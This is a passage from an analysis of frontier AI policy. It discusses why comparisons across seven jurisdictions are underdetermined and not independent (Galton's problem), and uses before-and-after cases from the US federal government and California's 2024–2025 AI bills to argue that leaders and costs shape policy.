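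If the seven explanations in the first table are treated as yes-or-no conditions, they can combine in 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 ways. With only seven jurisdictions, at least 121 of these combinations have no example. Dozens of accounts will therefore fit the record equally well, and adding rivalry, incidents and shared experts as conditions increases that number.

The cases also aren't independent. If South Korea copied its threshold from the United States, the two countries count as only one observation about thresholds. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 about societies that borrow customs from their neighbours. Wiener adds that differences within a system can be larger than differences between systems, and that a snapshot can make a temporary position look like a settled pattern. For example, the federal government's record looked very different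 in June 2026 than it did in May.

Wiener and colleagues used random sampling to study earlier risks, but there are too few frontier AI policies to sample. The best substitute is to compare one government with itself over time, since most of the possible causes then stay the same. In January 2025, the United States changed presidents and dropped its reporting duties, while the public, Congress, the courts, the labs and the rivalry with China were much as they had been a week earlier. This is good evidence that leaders matter, at least where policy rests on executive orders.

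California offers another such comparison, because the governor, the bill's sponsor and the companies lobbying against it were the same in 2024 and 2025. Newsom vetoed the stricter 2024 version and signed the milder 2025 one. The difference in cost to industry is the obvious explanation, but the expert report he had commissioned may also have influenced him. It came out between the two bills and recommended much of what he signed.
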